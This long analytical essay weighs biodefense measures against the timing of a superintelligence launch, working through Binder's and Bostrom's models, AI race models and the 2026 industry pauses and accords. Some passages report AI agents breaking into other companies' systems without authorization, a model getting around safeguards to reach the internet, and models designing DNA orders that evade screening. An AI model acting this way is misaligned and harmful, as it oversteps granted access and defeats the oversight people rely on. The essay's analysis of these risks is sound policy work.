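Snyder-Beattie argues for physical barriers because defenders cannot list every germ that an attacker might choose. Soviet weapons scientists tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and bred plague that resisted many antibiotics, and mirror bacteria would have been missing from most lists a few years ago. But any pathogen has to get into a body, and the lungs are the easiest way in. To cause a catastrophe, it also has to spread widely, which leaves genetic traces. Masks and genetic sequencing therefore don't depend on guessing the attacker's choice. Moulange broadly agrees and particularly likes the idea of making buildings nearly free of pathogens. Kaelber recommends preparing for pandemics of known viruses, because he expects near-term attackers to modify one.

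Supporters of permanent air cleaning, including the former far-UVC researcher, object that people are too careless with masks. A reusable respirator gives its 100-fold protection only if the wearer never takes it off in shared air. Someone who removes it for a tenth of the time breathes in 10.9 percent of the original dose (10 percent unmasked plus 1 percent of the other 90), which is only about a ninefold reduction. Fear of certain death might make people careful, as Snyder-Beattie expects, but they would still have to eat and sleep. His plan therefore depends on clean places to do both, and the method for making those places is its least tested part.

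A stealthy virus is a problem for any defense that starts only after an outbreak is detected. HIV takes eight to ten years to cause severe illness and had spread for decades before doctors identified it, and Snyder-Beattie worries about an airborne equivalent. Slower spread would give defenders more time. If infections doubled every month instead of every three days, a network that detected the virus at one infection per thousand people would give almost ten months' warning instead of one. Recognizing the threat may be harder. Laboratories would find an unfamiliar sequence in sewage with nobody visibly ill, and a government would have to decide whether to close schools over it. Air cleaning that already runs in every building would not require that decision.

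Releasing several viruses at once would strain vaccines most. Factories that can vaccinate 70 percent of the world in six months would need about 18 months for three viruses, if each vaccine needed the same capacity. Moulange points to vaccines meant to protect against a whole family of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses. Several are in mid- and late-stage trials. Governments could give them to soldiers and essential workers before any attack, which he thinks would also discourage attackers. Someone designing a virus could still choose a family with no such vaccine.

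Mirror bacteria could defeat every defense in the table, as Snyder-Beattie largely accepts. Avoiding infected people, for example, would not protect anyone from bacteria in the soil. Moulange considers mirror bacteria an extinction-level danger and says experts put them ten or more years away, though some leading biologists fear AI could bring them sooner. In their interview, Wiblin suggested that AI could meaningfully help build them only in a state program. If so, prevention is much more promising for mirror bacteria than for influenza, because few laboratories could do the work and none has a strong reason to finish it.

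Other experts would put prevention first for ordinary pathogens too. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that closing basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefense would give the most for the money. The lack of compulsory DNA screening was one of those gaps when they spoke in early 2026. Moulange's organization calculated that compulsory screening would be worth the cost for Britain even if no other country adopted it.

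Screening also has weaknesses. In SecureBio's test, models including Claude Opus 4.6 could design DNA orders that worked or orders that evaded screening, but not orders that reliably did both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that later AI agents beat the median expert in tests of evading screening. RAND, whose strategy combines nine measures, warns that no single safeguard can stop a determined user of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Götting also favors combining imperfect safeguards. Most of Snyder-Beattie's own spending goes to prevention, so he agrees with more of this than the dispute suggests.

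The value of each layer depends on the others. Suppose AI has raised the yearly chance of a large epidemic to 1.25 percent and a response program would halve the deaths. Without prevention, the program is equivalent to removing 0.625 percentage points of risk. If prevention has already lowered the chance to 0.4 percent, the program is equivalent to removing only 0.2 points, so whichever layer a government buys first looks like the better investment. In practice, the two layers together would protect less than this calculation implies, because attackers skilled enough to evade screening are also the most likely to plan around masks and vaccines. However, a government can buy respirators for its own power plant workers next month, whereas screening and model safeguards need many countries and companies to cooperate.

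Wiblin describes a more pessimistic view that he hears from people who worry mainly about AI systems escaping control. They think a hostile advanced AI could easily produce many pandemic viruses, or even mirror bacteria, so spending on resilience would achieve nothing. Moulange disagrees. If the pessimists are right, masks and filters would fail against a hostile superintelligence, which would weaken the case for narrow defenses as insurance against a failed launch. But that would be no reason to launch sooner unless an aligned system would arrive first and be strong enough to stop the hostile one.

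## Models of how long to wait for superintelligence

Masks, clean air and early warning make waiting less dangerous, so they make a longer wait worthwhile. How much longer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of launching superintelligence. Damon Binder published a short model of this tradeoff in 2021, and Bostrom's 2026 paper cites it and develops a more elaborate one. The two models have nearly the same mathematical form, but Binder measures outcomes by humanity's survival and Bostrom by the remaining years of people now alive. With the same starting risk and rate of safety progress, the best launch date is about 30 years away in Binder's model and three and a half months away in Bostrom's.

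### Binder's model

Let *b* be the background hazard and *r*(*T*) the risk that a launch in year *T* ends in catastrophe. Humanity survives until year *T* with probability e^(−*bT*), and the launch then goes well with probability 1 − *r*(*T*). The chance of a good outcome is therefore

*W*(*T*) = e^(−*bT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. At the best date the two effects cancel, which happens when

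−*r*′(*T*) = *b* × (1 − *r*(*T*))

The left side is how fast launch risk is falling. The right side is the background hazard, reduced slightly because a catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. Waiting helps as long as the left side is larger.

Binder then assumes that launch risk falls at a steady rate *k*, so that *r*(*T*) = *r*₀e^(−*kT*), where *r*₀ is the risk of launching today. The left side becomes *k* × *r*, and solving for *r* gives the risk at which to launch:

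*r*\* = *b* / (*b* + *k*)

In his example, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, so the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Today's launch risk doesn't affect the threshold, only how long the world has to wait to reach it. The wait is ln(*r*₀/*r*\*)/*k* years, or zero if the risk is already below the threshold.

A steady background hazard also limits how long it is worth waiting, however slowly safety improves. If the hazard is *b* per year, waiting *T* years gives a chance of survival of at most e^(−*bT*). Launching today gives a chance of 1 − *r*₀, where *r*₀ is the current launch risk, so the best wait is never longer than −ln(1 − *r*₀)/*b*. For a 20 percent launch risk and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that limit is 223 years. Over a long enough wait the background hazard would almost certainly end humanity, so even a very dangerous launch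 eventually becomes the better choice.

In his model, Binder treats all good outcomes as equally valuable, ignores the lives people lead before the launch, and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. He also assumes that anyone who tries to build a superintelligence succeeds, though this matters less than it seems, because a failed attempt that does no harm leaves the choice unchanged.

### What halving the hazard would do

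Suppose launching today would carry a 20 percent risk and a biodefense program cuts the background hazard from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for several launch dates.

| Launch in year | Launch risk by then, percent | Good outcome at 0.1 percent hazard, percent | Good outcome at 0.05 percent hazard, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
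| 20 | 2.7 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| 37 | 0.5 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 94.1 | 97.0 |

The threshold falls from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. This moves the best launch date from year 30 to year 37, because a risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year takes seven years to halve. The chance of a good outcome rises from 96.1 to 97.7 percent.

Almost all of that gain comes from the lower hazard during the first 30 years. If the world built the defenses and still launched in year 30, the chance would be 97.5 percent, and waiting the extra seven years would add less than 0.2 percentage points. The defenses would therefore be worth having even if developers did not delay the launch.

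The best achievable chance of survival depends only on the ratio of *b* to *k*. Doubling the speed of safety progress would therefore raise it to the same 97.7 percent as halving the hazard, but with the best launch in year 18 instead of year 37. A funder who cares only about survival should compare the prices of the two. One who also wants superintelligence to cure diseases has a reason to prefer faster safety research.

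The same formula refines the invented example from the start, in which 14 years of safety work cut launch risk from 10 to 5 percent. That risk falls by about 5 percent a year, half as fast as in Binder's example. Waiting the full 14 years is better than launching today only if the hazard is below 0.39 percent a year, but waiting at least a little is better at any hazard below about 0.55 percent. At 0.6 percent, launching immediately is best and gives a 90 percent chance of a good outcome. If a biodefense program cuts the hazard to 0.3 percent, the best launch date moves to about 11 years away, but the chance of a good outcome rises only to 91.1 percent, because launch risk is a much bigger danger than pandemics in this example.

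### How much of the hazard is biological

If biology accounts for less than half of *b*, biodefense alone can't halve it. The highest estimate of extinction risk from an engineered pandemic in the 2008 expert survey was about 0.02 percent a year, a fifth of Binder's hazard. Eliminating that risk would delay the best date by only about two years and raise the chance of a good outcome from 96.1 to 96.7 percent. The newer forecasts concern epidemics that fall far short of extinction, so they can't be used to estimate *b*.

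Binder's 0.1 percent a year is only an assumption. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* quotes Toby Ord's argument that a natural extinction risk above 0.1 percent per century is incompatible with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. Binder's figure is about a hundred times that limit, so nearly all of it must come from human activity. If the only risk were natural and equal to Ord's limit, the best launch date would be about 76 years away.

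A government that cared mainly about its own survival would also use a different *b* from humanity's. If it put its yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent, it would launch at a risk of 9 percent, after about eight years. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could therefore make catastrophe more likely. If the technique cut launch risk from 12 to 5 percent, this government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk reached 1 percent. Biodefense doesn't have this side effect in the model because a lower hazard makes every actor more patient, though it wouldn't make this government much more patient if the danger it fears is war.

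### Counting the lives of people now alive

Bostrom, by contrast, counts only people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is as bad as death from cancer for someone who would otherwise live another 40 years.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine would hold everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with risk *x* then raises life expectancy if

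(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. The threshold comes entirely from the assumed life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 60 in place of 1,400 and a threshold of 33 percent.

The timing model adds safety progress. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly hazard of death before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ the hazard afterward, 1/1,400. The launch risk at which to stop waiting is

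*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

This is almost Binder's formula, but it replaces humanity's chance of extinction with a person's chance of dying from any cause, which is 25 times as high. With *k* at 10 percent a year, this raises the threshold from 1 percent to 19.4 percent, and a launch risk of 20 percent falls to that threshold in three and a half months.

The program that moved the best launch date in Binder's model by seven years lowers the yearly hazard by 0.05 percentage points. In Bostrom's model it moves the date by only two months, because the yearly hazard there is 2.5 percent. The 240,000 pandemic deaths a year that Glennerster and colleagues expect add only 0.003 percentage points to the average person's yearly hazard. Bostrom's case for an early launch therefore rests almost entirely on deaths from aging and ordinary disease.

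Other assumptions change the best date more. If people discount future years at 3 percent, the best wait in this example grows from three and a half months to 2.4 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, waiting is no longer worthwhile. By the same formula, a person with 60 years left would want to wait about four years, while a person with ten years left would accept an immediate launch at any risk below about 50 percent. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best date earlier.

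His more elaborate models divide the wait into the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence and a deliberate pause afterward. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system, then slow as they exhaust the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version, developers also run periodic safety tests, and the best plan depends on the results. They launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

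### If death rates fall or rise

If ordinary death rates fell, the best wait would be longer. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as die in 9.5 years at current rates, because the 45 years after the slowdown would bring only as many deaths as 4.5 years do now.

In his calculations, even if death rates drop all the way to the post-launch level as soon as general AI becomes possible, the best pause lengthens but "not dramatically so". This is because most of the safety gains come early in the pause, and with a 3 percent discount rate people remain impatient even if they are in little danger of dying. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause is much longer when the initial launch risk is high.

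Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise, given the dangers he expects from systems close to general intelligence. He finds that doubling the death rate, from 2.5 to 5 percent a year, shortens the best pause only modestly. To cause such a doubling on their own, pandemics would have to kill about 200 million more people in an average year.

### Critics of the paper and Bostrom's replies

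In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom first objects that the models leave out future generations, a strange omission for a philosopher whose earlier work helped make them central. He also objects that the models measure well-being and mostly ignore what people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He is especially scathing about cases where the model favors an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. These cases arise only when safety research makes almost no progress, so waiting would gain nothing.

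Haggstrom's third objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He would require approval from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took such a gamble. The objection also applies to Binder's model, which doesn't specify who decides either.

Haggstrom also expects readers to use the paper as an argument for speed, while its author can always answer that he was only exploring one moral view. The paper states that its analysis by itself supports no particular policy, and it lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire. Still, people will remember its slogan, which favors moving quickly, better than its caveats.

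Bostrom does not seem to have answered Haggstrom directly, but he replied to similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more complex view. He had also planned to analyze timing in terms of humanity's long-term survival, but dropped that analysis because the paper was already too long. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critics agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

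Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader suggested letting the present generation give up 10 percent of its life expectancy for their sake. If the launch risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch about nine years away, with a remaining risk of 32 percent and a life expectancy of 774 years. Accepting 696 years instead would allow a wait of almost 22 years and cut the risk to about 16 percent. Because this small concession halves the chance of extinction, the person-affecting results are a poor guide for anyone who doesn't hold that view completely.

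Another reader noticed that the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with very long lives for the remaining 3 percent. Most people would call the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it may leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure is only the risk below which life expectancy rises under the model's assumptions, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

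Some readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary and claimed that a million years would favor immediate launch almost everywhere. That is true in the simplest calculation, but in the timing model the example's threshold would rise only from 19.4 to 20 percent. If superintelligence instead added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 6.7 percent and the best wait would be 11 years. Others objected that the paper barely considers longevity medicine and omits the preservation of bodies for later revival. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would lengthen the best wait, but said that progress on longevity had been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

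### When AI raises the danger first

Binder's main example keeps the background hazard constant until superintelligence is launched. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the hazard will rise first, because AI speeds up dangerous knowledge along with the rest of biology. It puts today's ability to make a pathogen that kills everyone at about zero, and predicts that the danger will fall again only when some system is powerful enough to prevent every attack. If this is right, racing toward such a system would also bring forward the dangerous years before it.

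Binder's reasoning still works when the hazard changes over time, if the total hazard accumulated up to the launch replaces *bT*. If AI packs a century of biological progress into a decade, as the post imagines, and the danger depends on how much science advances, then a century at 0.1 percent a year becomes ten years at 1 percent a year. The table assumes that those ten years begin in year 5, that the hazard is 0.1 percent a year otherwise, and that launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

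| Hazard from year 5 | Launch in year 5 | Launch in year 8 | Launch in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | 87.4 | 90.3 | 96.1 |
| 1 percent a year for ten years | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| The same, halved by defenses | 87.4 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| 1 percent a year until the launch | 87.4 | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| The same, halved by defenses | 87.4 | 89.2 | 86.9 |

The entries are percentage chances of a good outcome. With a ten-year rise in extinction risk and no defenses, launching early and waiting until year 30 are almost equally good when the risk during the rise is 1 percent a year, or nearly 10 percent in total. A lower risk favors waiting, and 1 percent a year is 50 times the highest figure for engineered pandemics in the 2008 survey. But the result depends on the starting launch risk. If launching today carried a risk of only 5 percent, an extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year during the dangerous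 decade would be enough to slightly favor launching before the decade ended.

The model supports part of the post's argument. A temporary rise in the hazard makes every outcome worse, and speeding up AI brings the rise closer without making the launch any safer. But once the dangerous years have started, the higher hazard is a reason to launch sooner, which goes against the post's argument. Whether hurrying is right then depends on what ends the danger. If only a guardian can end it, waiting until year 30 is much worse than launching in year 8. If defenses or treaties will end it within a decade, the two dates are about equally good, and cheaper protection in the meantime makes waiting the better choice. Even if the danger never ends, halving it moves the best launch from year 8 to about year 14 and raises the chance of a good outcome from 87.9 to 90.4 percent.

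Readers of the post disputed whether the hazard must rise. One pointed to cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos model can find security holes in software but a developer with even a short lead can use it to fix them first. This reader thought the post assumed that AI speeds up biology without speeding up the work of managing it. Another replied that defenders probably win in cybersecurity, but that what is known about biology is less encouraging. An attacker could target crops or wild ecosystems as well as people, and the world has not built the air filtering and sewage monitoring that COVID-19 showed it needed. The comparison also fails because masks have to be manufactured, whereas a software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight.

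The same reader doubted that today's ability to make an extinction-level pathogen is near zero, guessing that for decades a state could have made one with about $100 million, but that none has wanted to. If so, the danger depends more on who gains the ability than on how far science has advanced, and checks on DNA orders and customers would matter more than the pace of research. A third reader objected to treating AI progress as something people can only speed up or slow down, since developers could also steer AI toward monitoring and defense, which would "buy a lot of time" even without ending the danger.

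### A short dangerous window

The guardian argument can still hold if the hazard rises, provided the dangerous period is brief. If a guardian arrives one year after AI starts to make biology much more dangerous, a hazard of 1 percent a year lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The rise would then be a weak argument against building superintelligence, and the danger of the launch would matter far more.

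A shorter wait for superintelligence leaves less time to make it safe. According to the post, people who expect slow AI progress often think an AI takeover is unlikely, yet slow progress means the longest exposure to dangerous biology. Biodefense is therefore most valuable to them, while people who expect a sudden jump have more reason to spend on safety research.

In the example above, waiting an extra year inside the window removes only slightly more risk than it adds. When launch risk is 12 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, another year of safety work removes about 1.2 points of launch risk and exposes the world to 0.9 points of background risk. Waiting is much more favorable if Bostrom is right that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system. In one of his scenarios, launch risk falls by 5 percent a year before the system exists, then by 70 percent a year for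 a short time, 25 percent a year for about another year, 5 percent a year for several more, and 2 percent a year after that. Binder's formula gives a separate threshold for each period, and waiting is worthwhile as long as launch risk is above that period's threshold.

| Period | Fall in launch risk per year, percent | Threshold at 1 percent hazard, percent | Threshold if defenses cut the hazard to 0.2 percent, percent |
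|---|---|---|---|
| First months with the real system | 70 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| About the next year | 25 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Several more years | 5 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Afterward | 2 | 33 | 9.0 |

Suppose the first period lasts four months, the second a year and the third five years, and that launch risk is 20 percent when the system first exists. After 16 months, launch risk falls to about 10 percent. Without defenses, the threshold for waiting through the third period is 16 percent, so the developer should launch, with an 89 percent chance of a good outcome. With defenses, the threshold is 3.8 percent, so the developer should wait the full five years. Launch risk then falls to 7.8 percent, and the chance of a good outcome is 91 percent. Defenses lengthen the best pause from 16 months to more than six years.

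On these numbers, a pause before the dangerous systems exist is also worthwhile, because the hazard is then only 0.1 percent a year and waiting is better than launching until launch risk has fallen to about 2 percent. The pause has to begin in time, and Moulange already thinks AI is crossing critical thresholds in biology. Defenses also have to be ready in time, since a factory that takes two years to build can't help in a one-year window. A government that expects a short window therefore has to buy masks and install detectors before the window opens.

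## Competition between developers and the risks it adds

Binder's and Bostrom's models of waiting assume that a single decision-maker picks the launch date. But companies in rival countries are competing, and any that waits may see another launch first. In such a race, developers or states trade safety for speed because they fear being second.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

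Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two hostile teams (*e* = 1), *μ* is 1, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Both start with complete safety. If one gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 percent, which is worth one point to it. The extra danger matters only if it wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses half a point. Each team therefore has a reason to cut safety. As both cut further, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. They stop at *s* = 0.5, where the gain from another cut equals the loss.

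The general solution is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. In the example, each team still wins half the time, as it would have if neither had cut safety, but the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases with *μ* = 1. The entries are percentage chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
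|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

In this model, more enmity between teams raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, except where skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Where skill hardly matters (*μ* near zero), the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

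Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capability makes things worse. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's skill is public, the leader gives up safety whenever the second team is close behind, and keeps complete safety only if its lead is at least *e*. Knowing what precautions rivals take, however, makes agreements enforceable, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

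*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which risky moves sped up progress but built up danger. Falling behind led players to develop less safely. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with boards and regulators, but the result agrees with the theory.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

The 2013 model covers safety but not time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how long competing companies take to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months. A common rule set to maximize their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4.1 percent.

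Two forces push the companies to go faster than the rule would allow. A catastrophe would destroy every company's stake, but each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The companies are also competing for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Even if each company counts only a third of the danger, ordinary impatience would justify forgoing a reduction of just 0.75 points to save a month, so competition for the prize has to explain the rest.

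That conclusion depends partly on how Gan calibrated the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the model attributes to the contest whatever the other motives can't explain. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, removing the contest closes between a fifth and two thirds of the gap in risk, depending on whether the other force is removed before or after it. If that probability is below about 12 percent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed speed.

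The policy results depend less on exact numbers. If one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry is much less safe than it would be under a common rule. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, still far above the 4.1 percent under the common rule.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, since none could get ahead. But the model includes only the danger of AI escaping control. Published findings would also reach people who want to make a pathogen, so publishing could add to the biological danger.

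### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems without authorization, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the incident at OpenAI would have been far worse with more capable agents. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to learn much from, but argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian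 governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet. The company said the pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

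Anthropic followed on November 30. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the delay uses up between 12 and 23 percent of the lead over China.

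Anthropic's six-week training delay is small compared with how fast the work is going. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year with six weeks lost still produces about 92 weeks of progress at the old rate. Smaller-scale research also continued during the delay, although the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

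Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more skeptical. The blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. New products also kept appearing on schedule. The delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But rivals can't match a pause they can't observe, which is a good argument for outside evaluators.

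Amodei accepts that voluntary steps aren't enough. In his second essay, he calls for federal legislation, including mandatory testing, and his proposal would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required at each step, and common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders are in effect asking for the binding rule that works in Gan's model. It is unknown whether their companies would accept a rule strict enough to delay them by years.

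### The White House accord and the talks with China

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the event but did not sign.

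The accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Companies are to monitor biological risks as well as cyber and chemical ones. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. On December 3 the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

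These audits could make each launch safer, and monitoring for biological misuse could help limit the spread of dangerous knowledge. But the accord doesn't limit speed, and in Gan's model developers race as fast as before.

Talks between the United States and China have a similar gap. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure would slow either country down, and Bessent expected the competition to continue. The alert channel is still useful because misunderstandings can feed hostility, which raises the risk in the race model.

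In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that measures inside one country can't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

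### Expert estimates of catastrophe from AI

How much risk a race adds depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, and specialists disagree widely about that. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a long forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters debated and revised their estimates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they invited. The AI Futures Project gave its judgments in 2026, as part of the worked example that Gan used.

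| Who | Event | Estimate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3 (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1 (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12 (median) |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | 5 to 10 (medians, depending on wording) |
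| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Catastrophe if companies develop at full speed | 75 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The same, with a government cap on assessed risk | 40 |

The rows give estimates for different events. Even on the same question, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The researchers also disagreed among themselves. Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of them gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Both surveys predate the systems and incidents of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what the same people would say now.

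Only the AI Futures Project gives separate risk figures for a race and a more careful launch. The 35-point difference between them is a small group's judgment about an illustrative scenario, and the group was arguing for a slowdown. A superforecaster who puts the total danger below 1 percent must think that racing adds less than 1 percentage point. The guardian argument is much stronger for such a person, unless the background hazard is just as small.

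### When one developer stops

Racing leaves developers less time for safety work and can push them to release models that spread dangerous biological knowledge before anyone has tested the safeguards. Stockpiling masks does not create that risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials who fear falling behind might also tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of superintelligence.

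Supporters of speed make a serious argument that if a careful developer doesn't win, a careless one may. Suppose a careful company would certainly launch first if it didn't wait, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that waiting a year would cut this risk to 9.5 percent. If its rival would launch with a 30 percent risk, waiting lowers the overall risk only if it gives the rival less than about a 2.4 percent chance of launching first. If the rival's risk were 12 percent, waiting would lower the overall risk as long as that chance was below 20 percent. So the case for going ahead without waiting depends mostly on how much riskier the rival's launch would be.

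Every developer can argue that it should keep going because less careful rivals would overtake it, but they can't all be the most careful. The argument is also weaker when a rule binds every developer, because no one falls behind by slowing down. It is a reason to think that one company's pause may achieve little, but not that a common slowdown would be a mistake. Many defenders of speed accept this in principle but doubt that China would comply with such a rule.

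Amodei calls another answer to the race the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had brought them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the two-team example, this would make safety less of a handicap. If recruits and customers rewarded caution enough to halve the advantage of cutting corners, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*, and the risk would fall from 50 percent to zero. With five hostile teams, it would fall only from 80 to 60 percent.

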